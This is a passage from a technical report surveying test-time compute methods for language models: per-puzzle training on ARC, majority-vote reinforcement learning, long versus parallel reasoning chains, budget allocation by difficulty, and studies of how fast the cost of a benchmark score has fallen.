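Few of these systems come with a clean comparison of results with and without test-time training. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model both ways on 30 synthetic puzzles, and it solved 6 with training and 2 without. Even if the trained model solved both of the puzzles that the untrained model did, a 4-to-0 split in either direction would happen by chance about one time in eight. On 18 inputs from real puzzles, the model solved 3 with training and 2 without.

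N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* reports a far larger gain. A 50-million-parameter model scored 9.0% on ARC-AGI-1 with one answer per input, and 47.75% after training on each puzzle. But the second score also allowed two attempts, chosen from 128 candidates. A fair baseline would have given the model the same number of candidates without the per-puzzle training.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on held-out ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose as a new adapter for each puzzle got more training on its demonstrations. The gain vanished in a control where the demonstrations kept their structure but had wrong outputs, so the model was learning something about the rule, not just getting used to the format.

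*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with the amount of training for two small networks, VARC (18 million parameters) and TRM (7 million). Each network trained on a puzzle for about 15,300 or 300,300 example presentations, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on other ARC puzzles. The table shows runs on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with 51 versions of each.

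| Network | Short training | GPU-seconds per puzzle | Long training | GPU-seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC, from scratch | 26.1% | 112 | 34.4% | 1,717 |
| VARC, pretrained | 34.9% | 112 | 39.4% | 1,717 |
| TRM, from scratch | 2.4% | 88 | 10.4% | 1,338 |
| TRM, pretrained | 28.0% | 88 | 33.0% | 1,338 |

Longer training helped in all of their comparisons, with a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It took 11 to 15 times as much GPU time, so accuracy rose about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, similar to the gain on some of the sampling curves earlier in this report.

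Pretraining was a better use of compute than long training on each puzzle. VARC's one-time pretraining took 86.5 GPU-hours. Short training after pretraining slightly outperformed long training from scratch and used about 1,600 fewer GPU-seconds per puzzle, enough to offset the pretraining compute after roughly 194 puzzles. Each figure comes from a single run, but for TRM the advantage of pretraining was too large to be noise.

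Training on more transformed versions can lower accuracy. With short training from scratch, VARC's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 16.1% when the number of versions rose from 51 to 1,001, because the network saw each version about 5 times instead of 100. Across ten matched comparisons, the extra versions helped TRM nine times and VARC three times.

### Networks trained only on the puzzles

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a 76,000-parameter network from random weights on only the puzzle it is trying to solve. Training looks for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's known grids, on the theory that a short description has to capture the rule. The same description then fills in the missing grid. Chollet and colleagues report 20% accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, at about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer GPU.

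Training on many puzzles together gives much more accuracy per dollar. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on all the puzzles at once. This took 1.5 hours on one GPU, or 13.5 GPU-seconds for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Training on each puzzle separately cut the score from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. Removing the per-task embedding, a learned vector that identifies the puzzle, cut it from 44% to 24%.

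The low cost per puzzle depends on having all the puzzles in advance. Someone with one new puzzle would need the whole 1.5 hours, or would have to adapt a network trained earlier. The original TRM also trained on the demonstrations of every test puzzle together, which the contest rules made impractical. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, estimated that the contest computer had about 1/32 of the compute needed, and fine-tuned a pretrained TRM instead.

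Parameter counts are also misleading here. The developer of the 67-cent model points out that TRM's count of 7 million parameters excludes more than 100 million embedding weights that also need training.

### The synthetic data behind the scores

The contest entries based on language models do much of their learning before the contest. NVIDIA researchers trained NVARC on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. NVIDIA describes the strategy as moving the complex reasoning offline, so that a small model only has to recognise and adapt familiar patterns. The 193 to 870 GPU-seconds of training on a test puzzle do not include this earlier training.

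Even VARC, which *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) presents as trained only on ARC data, originally used about 400,000 extra pairs from RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of known ARC rules. VARC scored 54.5% with those pairs, and its best score without them was 40.0% in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests.

However, more synthetic data doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 rules, checked that no two behaved the same, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. Adding these puzzles to NVARC's training did not improve on the version trained further on real puzzles. The synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. For example, all the input grids had six colours, and only 10% of the outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. A model that adapts to each puzzle still seems to need earlier training on similar puzzles.

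### Using the majority answer as a reward

Most questions don't come with solved examples. Test-time reinforcement learning gets its training signal from a majority vote instead. As *TTVS* (2026) sets it out, each sampled solution gets a reward of

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y\*, and 0 otherwise

where aᵢ is the solution's final answer and y\* is the answer that won the vote. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats.

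Zuo and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *TTRL*, found that the trained model could be more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its rewards, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true answers. Beating the vote is surprising, because training on a single problem can only make the vote's winner more common. The extra accuracy probably comes from training on many problems together, since what the model learns on problems where the vote is right can help it on problems where the vote is wrong.

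Even where training on the test problem is more accurate than voting, it may not be at equal compute. Voting needs one batch of samples per problem, while training draws new batches throughout and also uses compute for the updates. Training makes more sense when many similar problems will follow, because the trained model can answer each with a single sample.

Training a model on its own votes can quickly reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the weak model from the baker's problem answers 16 on 40% of its samples, the correct 15 on 30%, and other numbers on the rest. If each round of training doubles the odds of 16, the most common answer, then after five rounds the model answers 16 on 96% of samples and 15 on only 2%. Before training, 20 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer for a verifier to pick. Afterwards, they would include one only 36% of the time. Voting without training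 would also have chosen 16, but it wouldn't have made the model's later attempts worse.

Researchers have tried to avoid rewarding the model for wrong majority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can replace a popular wrong answer with a correct one.

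Better training rules can do only so much without outside help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors in the labels into two parts. One is chance, because a small sample may not show the answer the model gives most often. The other is bias, when that answer is wrong, which generally can't be detected from the model's own samples. The paper's method reduces the harm from chance but leaves the bias in place. It matched or beat the strongest earlier version of test-time reinforcement learning in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the comparison doesn't show how either version would do against plain voting with the same compute.

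### Training on one open problem

When a program can score a model's attempts, no vote is needed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) kept training a model on its own scored attempts at a single unsolved problem. For code that runs on a GPU, for example, the reward is 1 divided by the running time, so faster code gets a higher reward.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, training on the test problem aims to produce one excellent solution. The model's average attempt and its performance on other problems don't matter, so a model that sets a record after 999 failures has done better than one that reliably produces good solutions but no record.

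Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new best results on almost all the problems they tried, using an open model. Their method also did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, another system for discovering programs, when both used the same model and the same amount of compute. This is one of the better-matched comparisons in this area. But they credit both their learning objective and their search procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from updating the weights. A test of the updates alone would compare the method with a frozen model that spends the same compute on more attempts.

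Updating a large model on everything it writes takes more compute than the writing itself. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) avoids most of that compute by training only a small guidance model, which suggests high-level changes for a larger model to carry out. If the larger model had 100 billion parameters, and the guidance model had 4 billion and wrote a tenth as many tokens, the updates would add about 1% to the arithmetic.

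### Serving an updated model

Providers keep costs down by answering many users from one copy of the weights, often in the same batch. Full test-time training needs a separate copy for each problem in progress. Adapters let users share the original weights, but the server still has to train, store and apply a different one for each problem. The user also has to wait for the training to finish, and NVARC's 193 to 870 seconds would be far too long for a chat.

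Keeping the updates avoids retraining, but models that keep training on their own labels tend to forget, so Wang and colleagues added a cache of earlier material to their method. If several users share the updated model, errors learned from one person's questions can affect everyone else's answers.

Test-time training is easiest to justify for a batch of similar problems with solved examples, or for one valuable problem whose answers can be scored automatically. An essay or a one-off legal question has neither solved examples nor an automatic score. Customers of closed models usually can't update the weights for each question, so they would have to spend the same money on more reasoning or more samples.

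## Dividing a fixed budget between methods

A budget for one problem can go into one long attempt or many shorter ones, and some problems can get a larger budget than others. Much of the later research on both choices starts from the 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues.

### The 2024 study on choosing by difficulty

Snell and colleagues tested two ways of using extra compute on competition problems. In the first, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its earlier answers, training it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. In the second, a process reward model picked among finished answers or guided a beam search.

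The revision model was trained only to revise wrong drafts, and it turned about 38% of its own right answers into wrong ones. The system therefore kept every draft and used a verifier or a vote to choose among them. With this selection step, revising in sequence narrowly beat drawing the same number of independent answers. With a budget of 128 answers, one long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, and several shorter chains worked best on hard ones.

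Beam search was more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets but lost its lead at large ones. On easy questions, a bigger search lowered accuracy, probably because it found wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. On moderately hard questions, beam search stayed ahead. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

Because of these differences, Snell and colleagues chose the strategy by question difficulty. To measure difficulty, they drew 2,048 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and sorted the questions by that share into five equal groups. A deployed system has no answer key, so they also tried measuring difficulty by the verifier's average score on the same answers. They picked the best strategy for each group on half of the test questions and measured its accuracy on the other half.

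With revision, 64 answers per question could beat best-of-256, using a quarter as many answers. With search, 16 answers nearly matched best-of-64. The reported saving is "more than 4×" in the abstract, up to 4× in the results sections, and 2 to 4× in the discussion, which is the safest figure to quote.

None of these figures includes the compute used to estimate difficulty. The estimate requires drawing 2,048 answers, which takes 32 times as much compute as the 64 answers that follow and more than ten times as much as the 192 answers saved. Snell and colleagues left this compute out to show what good allocation could achieve, and noted that a real system could reuse the same samples to solve the problem. The saving also depends on a model fine-tuned to revise its answers, a verifier trained on that model's output, and questions that the model sometimes gets right.

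### A small model with more compute against a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer should pretrain a model with 14 times as many parameters or give the small one more inference compute. The larger model needs M = 14 times the compute for both pretraining and inference. If the small model gets the same total, its inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R

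where R is the number of tokens the model will write in use for each token of pretraining. The 3 is there because a pretraining token takes three times the arithmetic of a generated one.

| R | Extra inference compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (little use) | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16× |

The small model generally did better when R was low or the questions were easy. The larger one did better on the hardest questions, and on moderately hard ones when R was high. The larger model answered only once, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when both get extra compute. The small model's strategy was also chosen using the answer key.

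Most readers are choosing between existing models whose pretraining somebody else has paid for. For them R is effectively infinite, so the small model gets only 14 times the compute.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in dollars with 2026 reasoning models. On 60 hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt each, at $0.103 per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 50 by voting among three attempts, at $0.144, and 52 by using a judge with three attempts, at $0.176. The stronger model was therefore both cheaper and more accurate. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, however, the two Flash methods cost less than Opus, at $0.072 and $0.088.

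On programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt at 1.3 cents each, which left little room for extra compute to help. Opus solved 93 at 2.8 cents each, or 99 after a missing software library was installed on the test machine. On 160 office-style workflows, extra compute raised Flash from 78 solved to 82 at best, while Opus solved 148. Before using many samples from a cheap model, it makes sense to check the price of one attempt by a better model.

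### One long attempt or several shorter ones

Sharma and Chopra (November 2025) reported in *The Sequential Edge* that running chains in sequence (depth) almost always beats running them in parallel (width). They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond with budgets of 3, 6 and 9 chains. The parallel chains were independent, while each sequential chain could see the earlier ones and was prompted to continue, look for errors and reach a more confident answer. A vote over all the steps then picked the answer, giving more weight to steps in which the model was more certain of its words.

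The sequential version won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one, but its gains were very uneven. On the two AIME sets, the two Qwen3 models gained 32 points on average and 46.7 at most. On GPQA, the other three models gained 2 points on average, or about four of the 198 questions.

The likely reason is that every chain was limited to 4,096 tokens. On a problem that took 6,000 tokens to solve, all the parallel chains were cut off before finishing. In the sequential version, each step could continue the previous step's unfinished work, so six steps amounted to one attempt of up to 24,576 tokens.

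In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) voted over eight samples from each of two models that Sharma and Chopra also used, but with higher limits per sample of about 8,000 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B and 5,000 for Qwen3-235B. The votes used an average of 32,000 tokens per problem for GPT-OSS-120B and 36,000 for Qwen3-235B, compared with a maximum of 36,864 for Sharma and Chopra's nine chains.

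| Model and benchmark | Nine parallel chains, limit 4,096 | Nine sequential steps, limit 4,096 | Vote of eight, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 46.7% |

In three of the four rows, plain voting with a higher limit per chain beat the sequential method. The sequential method did better in the last row, and I don't think the limit explains all of that difference. The two papers may also have used different prompts and reasoning settings, and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

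Sharma and Chopra matched the maximum number of output tokens but did not count input tokens. If all six steps reach the limit, the later steps reread 61,440 tokens of earlier work, 2.5 times as many as the model writes. A provider's discount on cached input would reduce the cost of this rereading but not eliminate it. Their best evidence for depth is a separate test with Qwen3-30B on GPQA, in which they forced both versions to use the full budget. At budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the sequential version stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead.

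Five months earlier, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. It tested budget forcing, which repeatedly adds "Wait" to make a model keep reasoning, on three small reasoning models. On grade-school word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% at its normal length of 385 tokens, 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at about 16,000. Voting over independent chains that together used the same 16,000 tokens raised accuracy to about 92%.

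Here the long chain was about 40 times the model's usual length, so almost all of the extra thinking came after the model would normally have answered. Ghosal and colleagues also used only the final answer, while Sharma and Chopra voted over the answers from every step, which protects a right answer if a later step changes it.

One paper cut chains off before they had finished, and the other extended them far past that point. To see how both results can be true, suppose the budget is 45,000 tokens, the model must answer when a chain reaches its limit, and all wrong chains give the same wrong answer.

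| Limit per chain | Chains | Accuracy of one chain | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 | 30% | 10% |
| 9,000 | 5 | 65% | 76% |
| 15,000 | 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 45,000 | 1 | 67% | 67% |

With the same total budget, nine short chains are much less accurate than one long chain, and five medium chains are more accurate than either. The budget should therefore go first to making each chain long enough that more length no longer helps, and then to running more chains. A small trial at several length limits shows how long that is.

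The best-matched comparison of the two comes from competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it and rewrite it. The model judges each program eight times. If any verdict is negative, it uses one of the negative verdicts to revise the program, for up to 16 rounds. The token counts include the checks.

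| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Independent attempts, ranked by verdicts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One chain of revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
| One chain of revisions | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 chains of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Adding depth improved accuracy more per token until accuracy levelled off at about 55%. Adding width then gained 6 points for 15 times the tokens. These results only show what a model can do after training for this exact procedure. The model's ability to check its own work also limited accuracy. In a test of an earlier version, eight independent attempts included a correct program 54% of the time, but the system picked a correct one only 48% of the time, even with eight verdicts on each attempt.

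Some tasks need a long chain of thought, whatever the model. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, describe problems about whether points in a network are connected, for which it can take exponentially many short chains to match one long one. For example, if the route between two points has 50 links, a chain that stops after 10 has to guess, and voting over many such chains only combines guesses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found something similar on long step-by-step procedures. When Gemma3 12B voted over short answers, using as many tokens in total as its chain of thought, it did only slightly better than with a single short answer and far worse than with the chain of thought.

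### Differences between models

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open models and compared the shorter and longer chains that each wrote for the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in its shorter chains, on both easy problems (95% against 72%) and hard ones (61% against 48%). Qwen3-32B was more accurate in its longer chains on hard problems (45% against 22%). They think the reinforcement-learning algorithm causes this difference between models, but they did not train models to test this.

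For a large budget, they recommend voting over as many samples as possible with every model. For a small budget, they recommend generating a single answer with models like Qwen3-32B, but for R1 and models without reasoning training, they recommend starting many samples and returning the first to finish.

The second piece of advice seems to rest on a counting error. For Qwen3-32B, the reported total for this method is 3,900 tokens, and the longest stretch a user had to wait for is 3,500. But eight samples were running at once, so by the time the first had written 3,500 tokens, the other seven had written about as many each, and the true total is nearer 28,000. Returning the first answer saves time, but a customer who pays by the token would still pay for most of the abandoned work. The method also cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 90% to 40%.

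*The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that keeping the shortest of several solutions gives more accuracy per token than voting. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that models think for longer on harder questions but that shorter chains for the same question are more often right, so the advantage of short solutions doesn't mean that hard questions need less thought.

### Spending more on some problems than on others

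The budget should go to the problems where another sample is most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one, which are usually those of medium difficulty. In the three-group benchmark from the discussion of voting, the model is right 90%, 50% or 20% of the time, and the last group has one common wrong answer. Taking 20 samples on every problem gives 71.4% accuracy. Taking 5, 20 and 1 samples on the three groups respectively gives 76.0%, with an average of 8.3 samples per problem.

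Getting all of that gain requires knowing which group a problem is in. The votes look much the same in the second and third groups, with the most common answer appearing in about half the samples, but that answer is right in one group and wrong in the other. A system that measures only agreement would give both groups 20 samples. It would average 14 samples per problem and score 71.4%, using 30% fewer samples with no gain in accuracy. Telling the groups apart takes a verifier or some other outside information.

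Tests on real models also find modest gains. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) used signs of uncertainty to pick 10% or 20% of questions to escalate. Accuracy was higher than with the best alternative, such as picking at random, by 0.3 points in two of the four tests, 0.7 in another and 4.4 in the last. A second experiment used the model's first answer to choose between three reasoning strategies, but this did not consistently beat using one strategy throughout.

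Agarwal and colleagues disagree with Snell and colleagues more directly, and conclude that the best strategy doesn't depend on difficulty. But their test was narrower. It had two levels of difficulty instead of five, defined difficulty by the average over all eight models, and did not include revision, where Snell and colleagues found the clearest effect. It did include beam search, but wider beams never did better than a single chain on either hard or easy problems.

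Predicting a problem's difficulty before answering it takes far less compute than drawing 2,048 samples. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into easy, medium and hard, using either a language model prompted with a few examples or a small fine-tuned classifier, and gives each group a fixed number of tokens. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) trains a small network on the internal activations of s1.1-32B, using 6,000 problems with difficulty labels from 1 to 5, and sends each question to the smallest model likely to solve it. The paper compares this method with random assignment, which is a weak baseline. A harder test would be to compare it with sending every question to the best single model that uses the same average compute.

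*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave seven open-weight and DeepSeek models several questions with one shared budget and found that they divided it poorly, so the software around the model has to set the limits. The simplest way is to stop sampling early, as in voting, because the samples that reveal a question's difficulty also count towards the answer.

### Which method to try first

Tasks in which the model acts on the world need separate treatment, because a system can't discard a bad attempt after, for example, sending an email. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, and most on plain question answering. On Yang and colleagues' workflows, drafting several plans and carrying out one lowered the average score by more than 4 points, often because a model failed to return a usable plan. Flash solved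 55 workflows when it reviewed its own progress every two turns, compared with 78 without these reviews.

In the table, a small budget is up to about four times the compute of one ordinary answer, and a large budget is 16 times or more. The signs in the last column come from a trial on problems similar to the real ones, ideally at least 100 with known answers.

| Situation | Try first | Reason | Sign that it is the wrong choice |
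|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, no check, small budget | One attempt at a higher effort setting, with room to finish | A chain that hits its limit usually scores nothing | Higher effort uses more tokens and solves no more problems |
| Short answer, no check, large budget | Voting with early stopping, plus a trained scorer if one exists | Wrong answers often scatter | Accuracy falls as samples are added |
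| Short answer, no check, tight deadline | Parallel samples, with a vote among the first to finish | The slowest sample would otherwise set the waiting time | The early finishers are much less accurate than the full vote |
| Program can check the answer, small budget | One attempt, then revision using the failed checks | A failed check shows what to fix | Successive drafts fail the same check |
| Program can check the answer, large budget | Several independent chains of revision | One chain levels off, and a new one may start from a better idea | New chains repeat the same mistakes, so coverage stops rising |
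| Program can check the answer, tight deadline | Many attempts at once, keeping the one that passes most checks | No attempt has to wait for another | Winners pass the visible checks and fail hidden ones |
| Free-form answer, no check, small budget or tight deadline | One attempt by the best affordable model, with full instructions | Software can't count votes, and self-review adds little | Readers often prefer a second sample to the first |
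| Free-form answer, no check, large budget | Best-of-n with a judge stronger than the writer | The samples differ in quality | Readers like the judge's picks no more than random ones |
| Actions that can't be undone | One attempt by a stronger model | Extra plans and reviews can do harm | Most failures come from running out of tokens, so a higher limit would help more |
| Many similar problems with solved examples | Test-time training | The model can learn the shared pattern | Sampling with the same GPU time scores as well |

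## Measuring how fast the cost of a given score has fallen

By several estimates, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Cheaper tokens, better base models and better use of the models all contributed, but it is hard to tell how much came from better use. Price changes can also change which system is cheaper, as DeepSeek's off-peak rate did in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests.

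### From a score to a trend

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond.
2. For each date, find the cheapest system then available that reached the score, and record its cost per task.
3. Plot the logarithm of that cost against time and fit a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which the cost falls each year.
4. Divide the fall among its causes.

The research organisation METR (2026) calls the cost in step 2 "expenditure at fixed score". It is finite only for systems that can reach the score at some budget. METR cites McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gain mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably. A cost trend at an old, easy score does not measure those gains. It would describe all the progress if each new model needed, say, a third of the old one's compute at every score.

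For step 4, the cost splits into three factors:

cost per task = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an older system needed 1,000 attempts to reach a score, and a newer one needs a single, longer attempt.

| | Older system | Newer system | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000× |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.5× |
| Price per million tokens | $60 | $2 | 30× |
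| **Cost per task** | **$3,000** | **$0.20** | **15,000×** |

The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total fall. Fewer attempts account for 72% of the fall, cheaper tokens for 35%, and longer attempts for −7% because they raise the cost. A real calculation also needs separate terms for input tokens and for any verifier.

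These shares show what changed but not why. Running the old 1,000-attempt method on the new model would cost $200, a thousand times as much as the newer method, but that saving may not come from an improvement in the method. The old model might never have reached the score in one attempt, and the new model may need only one because it is a better model.

When a user can recognise a correct answer, a simpler measure is the average cost of getting one, including failed attempts. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed this "cost-of-pass" in 2025, and METR gives it as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that charges 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 50 cents per correct answer, while one that charges 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time costs 33 cents. The measure assumes that retries are independent and that checking answers is free.

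### *The Price of Progress*

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT published *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They collected token prices from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. They used the cheapest provider's price for each model, from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs to get the price of running the whole benchmark once. This produced 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

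They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls 5.3-fold each year.

The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier model had already beaten on both score and price, because a buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

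| Benchmark | Yearly fall, main sample | 90% interval | Main sample, open-weight models only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too little data | 1.6× |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so those data are consistent with no fall at all.

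The column for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, is meant to separate technical progress from the effects of competition. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the GPUs that run it. A closed model's developer can charge much more at first and cut the price when rivals appear. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the two trends to shrinking profit margins.

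They remove hardware progress by division. Earlier research by Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed amount of GPU performance drops by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing the open-weight trends by 1.43 leaves 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on the AIME set. The full split is

GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 1.2 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

AIME: 11.7 = 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

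so the paper puts algorithmic progress at about 3× a year. The estimate is rough. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and when the sample includes every open-weight model, the factor drops to 0.85, meaning that prices rose slightly once hardware is taken out. The choice of sample matters because a later model that only matches an earlier score gets into the main sample only if it is cheaper. That rule suits a buyer who always picks the best deal, but it also steepens the trend.

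"Algorithmic" here includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. It includes almost none of the voting, verifier and search methods from earlier sections. Epoch AI often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times, but Gundlach and colleagues divided the tokens by the number of runs. Every system in the data therefore makes one attempt per question, and the whole fall in cost comes from changes in tokens per attempt and price per token.

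An earlier LessWrong post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs cut that number, while speculative decoding and better caching cut the price per parameter. The post also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. If that continued, methods that mainly process input tokens, such as scoring finished solutions with a reward model, would have gained more from falling prices than methods that generate many output tokens.

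### How much progress came from spending more

*The Price of Progress* also estimates how fast scores rise at a fixed price. In the main sample, the logit of the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year once the regression controlled for the price of running the benchmark. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Roughly half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

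The drop was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA Diamond result depends on the sample. Among the seven models that set a new record when they appeared, the trend was 1.00 with or without the price control. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of price, so this doesn't refute the result from the larger sample, but "about half" is only a rough estimate. It is also only an association, since newer models differed from older ones in many ways besides price.

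The AIME result seems to conflict with Ord's, in which longer chains of thought accounted for 92% of one model's gain on the same problems. Part of the difference is that Ord held the number of tokens fixed, while Gundlach and colleagues held spending fixed. As tokens got cheaper, the same spending bought a longer chain, so controlling for spending removes less of the gain than controlling for tokens would.

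While the price of any given score fell, the price of the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For example, if inference gets 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

### Newer price series

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The study found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023.

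The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The decline slows from 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year, to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Since token use fell 8.6-fold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so an index of token prices would have shown an increase.

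Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from 2025, has that weakness. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models above a given score and found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Its main index compares models of equal capability and fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Zhu built it from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and 4,605 benchmark scores combined into one capability scale. A simpler index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It misses most of the change because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

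| Series | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 estimate | Price per token, cheapest model above a score | Three years to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of one benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 12× |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath at 27% | Cost of one benchmark run | April to December 2025 | About 5× |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question, cheapest way to a score | Since 2023 | 13× |
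| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

Most of the gap between 1.7 and 13 comes from measuring different things. Zhu averages over the models on sale, including the many that are poor value, and counts tokens instead of finished answers, which misses the savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But the token counts for that test came from a single measurement in summer 2026, applied to every earlier month, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Someone who always switches to the cheapest system that does the job should expect a rate closer to Roodman and Bye's, while a company that stays with one model will see its price barely change.

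Epoch AI estimates that training-compute efficiency improves several-fold a year. Such estimates measure the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, not the cost of each answer.

### Savings from methods alone

Measuring what better methods contributed requires keeping the base model the same. Several studies in earlier sections report how much less compute a method needed to match an older method's accuracy. The table lists these results in order of the method's date.

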